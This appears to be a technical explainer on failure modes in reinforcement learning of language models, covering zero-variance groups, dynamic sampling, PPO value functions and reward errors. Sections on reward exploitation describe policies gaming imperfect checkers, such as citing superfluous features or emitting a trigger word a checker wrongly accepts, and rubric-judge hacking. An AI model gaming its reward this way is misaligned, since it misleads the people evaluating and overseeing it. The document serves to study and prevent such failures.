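Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe *template collapse*, in which a policy writes varied reasoning that hardly depends on the prompt. They study agents that act over several turns, for example in planning tasks or on websites. With $X$ as the prompt and $Z$ as the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

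The last term measures the variety among responses to one prompt, and logged entropy approximates it. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information the reasoning contains about its prompt.

Suppose a batch has two prompts and the policy chooses evenly among four lines of reasoning for each. Its entropy per prompt is 1.39 nats. If the prompts have no lines of reasoning in common, the mutual information between prompt and reasoning is 0.69 nats. If they share the same four, the mutual information is zero, but the entropy per prompt is still 1.39 nats.

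To detect template collapse, RAGEN-2 computes the likelihood of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the policy uses the prompts, the true prompt should usually give the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, chance accuracy at identifying the true prompt is 1.56%, so a fall towards that level indicates template collapse. Across the paper's experiments, one version of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. Because 0.39 is a moderate correlation, the measure can supplement task accuracy but not replace it.

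The test needs no second model, but it multiplies the scoring work. For 512 responses and 64 prompts, it requires 32,768 likelihoods. Scoring a small random sample every few steps would reduce this work.

The proposed cause is a weak reward signal. When all responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, the task gradient carries little information, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus still affect the update. The team sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. Those terms do not reward attention to the prompt, so they can gradually erase the differences between answers to different prompts.

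An entropy bonus can therefore keep entropy from collapsing while the policy stops responding to its input. To address this, the team proposes ranking the prompts in each batch by reward variance and training only on the highest-ranked ones, which together account for a chosen share of the total variance. They report that this improves task performance and makes outputs depend more on the prompt across planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

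## Why does the mean reward stall or fall?

The weak reward signal suspected of causing template collapse can also stop a policy from improving. Other faults also make the mean reward stall or fall, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, harder prompts help a policy that already solves every problem but not one that solves none. In the table, an independent score means held-out accuracy, human judgement or a scorer not used in training.

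| Cause | Training reward | Independent score | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning signal | flat | flat | most groups have zero variance, and the gradient is small |
| Exploited reward | high or still rising | stalls or falls | responses gain a feature that the scorer overrates |
| Wrong or badly scaled reward | flat, capped or falling | may even rise | known good responses receive low scores |
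| Broken policy | falls | falls | text is unfinished, repetitive or very short |

*Reward collapse* usually means a lasting fall in the mean training reward after it had risen, but Song, Cai and colleagues used the term in 2023 for a defect in the training of the reward model.

### When all responses earn the same reward

Zero-variance groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are common both when a policy nearly always succeeds and when it usually fails. At a success rate of 8.3%, half of all groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that this threshold falls to 4.2% with 16 responses and 2.1% with 32. Doubling the group size therefore helps a policy near the threshold but does little for one far below it.

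The same mean reward can hide very different shares of uniform groups, in which all responses succeed or all fail. If a policy solves each prompt half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform. If it solves half the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the mean reward is the same, but 92% of groups are uniform. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that the uniform share rises as a policy improves but levels off below 100%, because some prompts continue to produce mixed results.

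Uniform groups also make the remaining signal noisier. If 80% of 512 prompts produce uniform groups, only about 100 prompts determine the direction of the update.

*Dynamic sampling*, introduced in DAPO, replaces these groups. It discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch contains only mixed groups. DAPO added this change last, and the AIME score rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of its five changes. The changes were tested in only one order, so the gain might have been different if dynamic sampling had been added first.

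If a share $z$ of groups is uniform, filling a batch takes $1/(1-z)$ times as many groups, or ten times as many at $z=0.9$. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes the filter for identifying a useless group only after the generator has produced it. DAPO's developers argue that extra sampling need not slow a run much, because the longest responses usually determine the generation time.

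*MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, measured the extra computation that dynamic sampling requires. With GRPO, 15.75% of groups had zero reward variance. Dynamic sampling eliminated these groups, but it sampled 1.866 times as many responses and lengthened each epoch from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. Replacing 15.75% of groups should require only 1.19 times as many responses, so most of the extra sampling probably came from how the program drew replacements. The ratings improved slightly, but the final system uses GRPO because of the extra sampling and training time.

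Learning curves can hide this extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that papers using dynamic sampling usually report learning steps, while the number of sampling steps may be five times as high. DAPO claims to have used half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but those steps are gradient updates and don't include the work of generating the discarded responses.

Dynamic sampling also cannot fix a run whose prompts are all too hard. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight responses contains both successes and failures, so compute would be better used on easier prompts or more supervised training.

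*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li et al., 2026) argues that dynamic sampling gives too much weight to wrong answers on hard prompts. With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, it multiplies the average advantage of a wrong response by 1.92 and leaves that of a correct one almost unchanged. But this happens because the average no longer includes the zero advantages from discarded groups. The advantages within each remaining group don't change. If one response out of eight is correct, it still gets +2.65, and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each.

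Their remedy doubles the advantage of correct responses on hard prompts. It raised average accuracy on seven math benchmarks by about 5 points over the best alternative, but it may work for a different reason from the one they give. They also reported the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate scores.

### Too much supervised training before RL

Aphale and Liu found that longer supervised training can leave GRPO with too little signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming solutions for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each of five checkpoints, with three random seeds.

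More supervised training before RL raised the initial success rate from 15.1% to 18.7% and lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. But it also lowered the best pass@10 reached during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%, so the checkpoint with the highest initial success rate was the worst starting point for RL.

In one run from the longest-trained checkpoint, the success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At the lower rate, 85% of groups would be uniform. Aphale and Liu calculated this share from held-out accuracy and did not count uniform groups during training. That many uniform groups could explain why the policy struggled to recover, but not the initial fall, because by the same calculation only 19% of groups were uniform when RL began.

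The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the checkpoint with the least supervised training and 55.3% for the one with the most. All five checkpoints scored lower after RL than before it. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with success rates of 35% to 41%, did not show the failure.

Another experiment used label smoothing, which spreads some probability across the whole vocabulary during supervised training. The initial success rate rose to 60%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups should be uniform, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during RL, so something other than uniform groups must have caused the failure. Before starting RL, practitioners can sample groups from a few hundred training prompts at the training temperature and count the uniform ones.

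### When the policy exploits the reward

The training reward can keep rising after quality has peaked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with the kind of setup that Ackermann and colleagues later used to study resets. A gold reward model of 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to train the smaller reward models that PPO then optimised against. If $d$ is the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score followed

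$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, it reaches 1.79 at a KL of 20 nats, falls to 1.40 at 60 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

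*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. In its theory, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(K,\log M)}$, where $K$ is the permitted KL and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3.

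The formula fitted their experiments closely, but those experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of using RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL for the same gain, so 12.6 nats is not a suitable limit for a PPO run.

With a verifiable reward, the policy can exploit false positives, which are wrong responses that the checker accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. To explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, a 4-billion-parameter model cites the features that decided the outcome. One imperfect checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it does not penalise irrelevant ones.

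After 150 steps, the policy scored 0.940 on this checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to cite extra features, in one case eight where three were enough. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In ten further runs, training on the imperfect checker always did worse than training on the exact reward, by varying amounts.

A high training reward does not always mean exploitation. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision, the policy earned the full reward almost immediately, and 137 of 150 steps had no learning signal. The true score hardly changed. Training reward was high in both this run and the exploited one, but the share of zero-variance groups distinguishes them.

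Whether a policy exploits a checker's false positives depends partly on how easily it can find them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes experiments that planted errors in an arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

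In simulations reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correctness fell throughout training when the initial share of exploits was 50%, but rose throughout when it was 10%. The number of checker errors alone is therefore a poor predictor of correctness. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two fixes that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

A better judge delays the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with two language models as judges. With the weaker judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In one comparison, the panel's score for the policy trained with this judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the score for a policy trained with the stronger judge,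 which had 92% agreement, was still rising at the end of training, at 0.316.

The gap between the training reward and a stricter score is worth logging, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes. But a wide gap does not prove harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.

### When the reward is wrong

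Checkers also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that found 38.5% of them were correct. The checker had most often rejected these because of differences in language, format or notation. If a checker randomly rejects 10% of correct answers, the training reward levels off at 0.9 even if the policy solves every problem.

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. On average, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by

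$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With error rates of 10% and 20%, $J$ is 0.7, which weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it. At $J=0$ the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones.

According to Gupta and Joshi, random reward errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula does not predict every outcome.

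Errors on individual responses can do more damage than errors on whole groups. In a group of eight wrong answers, one random false positive gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get. If the checker reverses 10% of individual rewards, 57% of these all-wrong groups contain at least one false positive. Dynamic sampling would make this worse, because it keeps the groups with false positives and discards the all-wrong groups that the checker scored correctly.

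The mean reward can also stall or fall because of the question a judge is asked. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent. In one version of the reward, a judge had to choose which of two outputs came from the real environment. When the prediction was almost identical to the real output, the choice was arbitrary, and training barely converged.

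A sign error is the extreme case, with $J=-1$. The bug that taught Ziegler and colleagues' model to write fluent but objectionable text reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, because the KL penalty was part of the reward and would have become a bonus for drifting away from the reference model. Reversing the penalty's own sign as well cancelled that effect. Running a few known good and bad responses through the complete reward code would have revealed the error.

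Penalties can also outweigh the reward for the task. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.001, a correct response of 2,000 tokens scores −1, while an empty response scores 0. Practitioners can catch this before training by calculating the total reward for a typical correct response, a typical wrong one and an empty one.

### A length reward that led to collapse

That check does not cover the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and groups of 16. In their main comparison, a correct answer earned 1 point plus up to 0.3 for brevity. The runs differed in the weight $w$ of a length-dependent penalty on wrong answers.

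Here, a run counts as collapsed when its mean reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens for MATH500, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 steps. The table gives MATH500 accuracy and mean response length, including the final answer. Before RL, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens per response.

| Penalty weight $w$ | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
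|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stable run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, other initialisation | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty collapsed, as did one of the two without one ($w=0$). Both $w=0$ runs still included the brevity bonus, and a run with no length term kept its accuracy. If the bonus alone caused half of all runs to collapse, all three runs with a penalty would collapse by chance one time in eight.

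The broader comparison is stronger evidence against the penalty. All eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, while one of the other six did. Even the stable run lost ability, as its score on OlympiadBench, a harder test, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to a penalty that grows with the length of wrong answers, but their formula for these runs, $-w(1-\ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is the reasoning length and $L$ the limit, penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. They also argue that advantages grow without limit as lengths become similar, but dividing by the standard deviation caps them at $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, in a group of 16.

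The same division by the standard deviation offers another explanation. In a group of 16 correct responses, only the brevity bonus varies, so standardisation magnifies it, as it does a KL penalty in the reward. As the policy solves more problems, more groups are entirely correct, and brevity affects training far more than its nominal weight of 0.3 suggests.

The second run at $w=0$ fits this account. Its average reward for correctness and brevity, estimated from the test results in the table, rose from about 0.97 before RL to 1.05 at step 400, then fell to 0.76 by step 1,200. This drop in the reward the policy was trained on distinguishes the collapse from exploitation.

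The share of zero-variance groups stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, but in the others it exceeded 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Lee and colleagues' method rewards brevity only in correct answers and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. It ended at 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens, but they tested it on only one small model.

### When the policy itself has broken

Sometimes the reward still measures quality correctly and falls because the responses have become worse. Gibberish, numerical disagreement between trainer and generator, and the way developers arrange the data can all cause this. Qwen-AgentWorld's developers split each multi-turn record into several training samples, so those samples began with the same long text, and training quickly collapsed. They solved the problem by using only one turn from each record.

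The distribution of reward scores can show the damage more clearly than the mean. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that its chat model's scores kept the same distribution while training was stable, then developed a long tail after the policy's outputs degenerated. If every response scores 1 and 5% of them then fall to −10, the mean drops only to 0.45, the same as if every score had fallen by 0.55.

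Practitioners can distinguish a broken policy from a changed scorer by saving responses from before the reward fell and scoring them again afterward. If the old responses keep their scores while new ones score poorly, the scorer has not changed. A policy that fails every problem produces only zero-variance groups, so a high share of these groups after the fall may be a result of the fall rather than its cause. Practitioners need logs from before the fall to check whether the learning signal disappeared first.

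## Why does the value function go wrong in PPO?

A PPO run can fail even when the scorer is accurate and each batch mixes good and bad responses. If the value function, also called the critic, makes wrong predictions, the policy learns from wrong advantages.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the value function should ideally predict the probability that the policy will go on to answer correctly. *TPPO* (2026) notes that this probability changes as training updates the policy, so a value function that was accurate at step 100 may be wrong at step 200.

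### From one reward to an advantage for each token

Let $s_t$ be the prompt and all tokens before position $t$, and $V(s_t)$ the prediction at that point. The *temporal-difference error* measures how much one token changes the prediction:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, $T$, where it equals the score $R$ of the whole response. The value after the last token is zero. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and language-model runs usually set it to 1. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up the errors from position $t$ onward, with weights that shrink with distance:

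$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose a three-token response earns 1 point, and the predictions before its tokens are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The errors are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6, which give these advantages:

| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda=0$, the second token gets a negative advantage because the predicted chance of success fell after it. This is useful credit assignment only if the prediction is right. At $\lambda=1$, the predictions at later positions cancel, leaving $\hat A_t=R-V(s_t)$. The prediction is then an ordinary baseline, so an error in it adds noise but no bias. But every advantage then also includes the random variation from all later tokens in the response.

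### Why long responses break the usual setting

The common choice of $\lambda=0.95$ comes from simulated robotics and video games. In the three-token example it gives nearly the same advantages as $\lambda=1$, but the weight of the final reward in a token's advantage, $\lambda^{T-t}$, shrinks exponentially with distance from the end. The weight is 0.006 for a token 100 positions before the end and about $5\times10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 positions before it.

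Almost all of the remaining weight falls on the value function's predictions within the next hundred tokens. The first token of a long response therefore gets practically the same advantage whether the final answer is right or wrong. An accurate value function makes up for this because its predictions already reflect how likely the answer is to be right. When the value function is inaccurate, its errors alone determine how the policy is trained on early tokens.

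The value function has the same problem in its own training, because its usual target is $\hat A_t+V(s_t)$. With $\lambda=0.95$, the target 100 positions before the end is 0.6% real reward and 99.4% later predictions. If every prediction is 5 points too high, fitting this target perfectly still leaves an error of 4.97. With $\lambda=1$, the target is $R$, and a perfect fit removes the error at once.

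### The VC-PPO study

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) studied the failure by training Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With standard PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and AIME accuracy fell with them. The reward rule gave no bonus for short answers, so the cause had to lie in the advantages, which were higher the earlier a token came in the response.

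The value function's bias came from its starting weights. Developers often initialise it from a reward model, since both networks turn text into a single number. But a reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete ones. When used as a value function, it therefore predicts a higher reward as the response progresses, even if the chance of success stays the same. Each rise adds a positive error to the advantages.

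Yuan and colleagues say only that the policy comes to favour early tokens. The end token's advantage could explain more specifically why responses get shorter. Suppose the predicted value is −0.6 after 200 tokens and 0.4 after 2,000. If the model stops with a correct answer, the end token's advantage is 1.6 at the early point and 0.6 at the later one. If it stops with a wrong answer, the advantages are −0.4 and −1.4. In both cases, the advantage is 1 point higher for stopping early.

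Their method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), makes two changes. The first is *value pretraining*: a fixed policy writes responses, and the value function learns to predict their actual rewards with $\lambda=1$ before RL begins. This stopped the collapse in length. The second, *decoupled GAE*, uses $\lambda=1$ for the value function's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages, where less noise matters more. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

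| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher than VC-PPO, at 49.4% versus 48.8%.

After 100 steps of RL, the AIME score rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150. The team suggests overfitting as a possible cause of the drop. In another test, they fixed $\lambda$ at 1 for the value function and varied it for the policy. Accuracy was 34.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1.

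That last result matches the run without decoupled GAE on both AIME measures and on GPQA, so that run probably used $\lambda=1$ for both networks. If so, it shows how much noisy advantages hurt the policy, not how much training the value function at $\lambda=0.95$ hurts. The comparison also lacks a run with decoupled GAE but no value pretraining.

### What VAPO and later recipes changed

*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes the missing comparison by removing components from its full recipe one at a time. With a model of the same size, the full recipe scored 60 in mathematics and plain PPO scored 5. The recipe scored 33 without decoupled GAE and 11 without value pretraining. The drop to 11 is the strongest evidence that a badly initialised value function can ruin a run with long responses.

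VAPO also adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $L$:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

The adaptation gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, and removing it lowered the score from 60 to 45. Other additions include a higher upper clip limit. Wang and colleagues note another, a KL penalty in the reward, which VC-PPO did not have.

The weight of the final reward at the first token is now about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long response. At $\alpha=0.05$, that is only $2\times10^{-9}$, so VAPO still relies almost entirely on the value function near the start. Later recipes rely on it less. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses $\alpha=0.4$, which raises the weight to 8%, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5, which raises it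 to 51%.

### How a value function diverges

A biased value function can still be stable. When a value function diverges, its loss grows and its explained variance falls below zero. *T1* (2026), a paper on a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a computer terminal, reports a run whose untrained value function began at an explained variance of −33.6, so the variance of its errors was 34.6 times the variance of the returns. Because the project used $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation of the advantages was nearly six times what it would have been with a constant prediction. Explained variance was negative on 30 of the 58 logged steps.

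Unbounded predictions make such errors possible. The value function usually ends in a linear layer, which can output 7 or −3 even if all rewards are 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so that a sound method should reach nearly full reward. At $\lambda=0.99$, predictions left the possible range and training became unstable. Stability returned when they passed the layer's output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the range:

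$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\right).$$

Explained variance can hide the problem if its targets contain the value function's own predictions. In the same experiment, it rose quickly towards 1 while training was still unstable. Measuring it against the actual rewards gives a meaningful figure.

Standard PPO also collapsed at $\lambda=1$ in these tests, but the value function may not have been the cause. Training was stable with the same kind of value function when the clipping rule limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio.

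Bad training data can damage a value function too. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, examined the practice of discarding unfinished responses, those that hit the length limit. If both the policy and the value function train only on finished responses, the value function learns the average reward of those responses, and the policy no longer has a direct incentive to finish. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its responses with an average reward of 0.6, and another finishes 10% with an average of 0.9. The second has the higher average among finished responses, but if unfinished responses earn nothing, its overall average is 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the first. In their coding run, the share of unfinished responses approached 100% while the reward of finished ones rose. Keeping all responses for the value function and discarding unfinished ones only for the policy worked better.

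They also found that prompts whose rewards vary widely dominate the value function's updates. Once the predictions are accurate, a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 produces gradients about ten times as large as one with 0.05, and these gradients are mostly noise. Dividing each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its rewards makes the gradients similar in size. With this change and smaller batches for the value function, none of three coding runs collapsed, whereas two of three collapsed without them.

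If the policy and value function share a network, a diverging value loss can damage the policy directly. The trainer then minimises a combined loss,

$$L=L^{\mathrm{PPO}}+c_V\,L^{V},$$

where $c_V$ sets the weight of the value loss. Suppose the policy's gradient has a norm of 0.1 and the weighted value gradient has a norm of 10. Clipping their sum to 1 shrinks the policy's part to about 0.01, and the update mostly serves the value loss. T1 avoids this by giving the value function its own full-size copy of the model. Its errors can then reach the policy only through the advantages.

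### How well the usual controls work

*Warm-up* trains the value function for some steps before the policy starts to change. The main evidence for it is VAPO's fall from 60 to 11 without it. In T1, explained variance was never negative in a run with a warmed-up value function and settled between 0.71 and 0.86, but that run also used different tasks and a different reward from the one that started at −33.6. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warm-up on their 1,460 problems. Warm-up also doesn't guarantee stability. Every method in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison had a 30-step warm-up, and all but their own collapsed on at least one task.

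*Value clipping* limits how far a prediction can move from its old value in one batch:

$$V_{\mathrm{clip}}=V_{\mathrm{old}}+\mathrm{clip}(V-V_{\mathrm{old}},-\varepsilon_V,\varepsilon_V),\quad L^V=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big((V-R)^2,(V_{\mathrm{clip}}-R)^2\big)\big].$$

With value clipping, if the old prediction is 0.1, the reward is 1 and $\varepsilon_V=0.2$, the gradient vanishes once the prediction passes 0.3. This prevents sudden jumps but also slows correction. At this limit, a prediction that is off by 5 needs at least 25 batches to recover through its own gradient. With one update per batch, value clipping has no effect, and neither does the clip on the probability ratio. T1 and Zhou et al. both use a limit of 0.2, but their ablations test other changes, so there is much less evidence for value clipping than for warm-up.

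*Reward normalisation* keeps the value function's targets on a suitable scale, provided that the scale stays fixed during training. T1 gives an agent one twentieth of a point for each test its work passes. If the reward were instead divided by the highest count in each batch, ten passed tests could be worth 0.5 in one batch and 1 in the next, and the value function would have to learn different targets for the same result. This argument is sound, but T1 does not report a run that tests it.

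Normalising the *advantages* is a separate step that can do harm. Dividing by their standard deviation in each batch keeps updates large even when the policy has almost nothing left to learn. Removing this step reduced overfitting in Qi and colleagues' small test and brought modest gains on 40,300 problems.

A *separate learning rate* lets the value function keep up with the policy. Yuan and colleagues set it at twice the policy's rate, Qi and colleagues at 10 times and T1 at 15 times. In T1's smaller test runs, raising the multiple from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat, so better value predictions do not always produce a better policy. Hou and colleagues instead made two value updates for each policy update, which raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.3% on AIME 2025 and from 69.8% to 74.8% on the harder BeyondAIME.

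### Accurate on average, flat within a response

Even a stable value function may not provide the detailed credit assignment that justifies training one. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped responses at intermediate points, sampled many continuations from each point and measured how often they succeeded. The success rate often changed sharply within a response while the value function's predictions barely moved, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions.

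The team attributes this partly to the $\lambda=1$ targets that cure the long-response bias. Every position in a response then has the same target $R$, and with $\bar V$ as the average prediction, the loss splits into

$$\frac1T\sum_t\big(V(s_t)-R\big)^2=\big(\bar V-R\big)^2+\frac1T\sum_t\big(V(s_t)-\bar V\big)^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within the response. This penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because with unlimited data the loss is still lowest when each prediction equals the true success rate at its position. It matters because the network is trained on only one outcome per response and neighbouring positions produce nearly identical gradients.

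Li and colleagues therefore apply the value loss at only three widely spaced positions in each response. This cut the prediction error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and it improved the trained policies at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. Practitioners can use the continuation test on their own runs, but they need many starting points because 16 continuations from each give a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points.

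### What critic-free training costs

GRPO avoids all of these failures by removing the value function. This also saves memory, since a full-size critic doubles what the model needs, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). However, GRPO doesn't estimate credit for individual tokens, and it gets no signal from groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

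Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe a method by its alignment $c$, the cosine between its average gradient and the true one, and its noise scale $\nu$. With $B$ responses per update, the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

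In an invented example, PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO reaches 0.30. With 10,000 responses, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO reaches 0.95. GRPO overtakes PPO at 1,500 responses because a larger batch averages out noise but cannot correct the bias from a poor value function.

In training, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as the number of responses per update grew. In mathematics, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO tied or beat every variant from 1,024 upward. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 responses matched GRPO with 512 on these tasks using about a quarter of the compute, but at 2,048 GRPO used 18–29% less compute than PPO.

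These comparisons probably favour PPO somewhat, because its value functions also received the reference solution or the grading tests. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. In the small control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored almost the same as PPO with light use of intermediate predictions, so the value function helped mainly as a baseline in those tasks.

### Who still trains value functions

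Most prominent reasoning models are trained without a value function. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and models from Kimi and MiniMax as examples. The main exceptions in 2026 are systems for agents, whose rollouts are long, resource-intensive and vary widely in length. GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, and *Le Critique* (2026) points out that this wait makes the data more outdated in asynchronous training. A value function can learn from each response as soon as it is finished, even if the prompt has only one response.

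Hou and colleagues' method does this, and Z.AI used it in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In their experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 27.0% when trained with GRPO using the same clipping rule and batch size. The quality of the value function mattered a great deal, as replacing the function with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 79.8%.

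*Li²SAO* (2026) shows how much of this depends on pretraining the value function. It reproduced the method without the original's pretrained value function, which is not public. GRPO then did better on single-turn reasoning, while training with the value function did better on multi-turn agent tasks after a slow start. *Li²SAO* therefore trains the policy with group comparisons until the value function has learned enough, then switches to one response per prompt.

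## Why can a run collapse when trainer and generator disagree or the data are stale?

Policy-gradient training depends on knowing how likely each sampled token was. That probability can be wrong because the generator and trainer compute slightly different values with the same weights (training-inference mismatch), or because the weights change before the trainer learns from a response (staleness). Both problems distort the probability ratio, but a remedy for one may not work for the other.

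### How the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most language-model training uses, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 three times gives exactly 1, because each result rounds back down. Adding the three small numbers together first gives about 0.009, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding.

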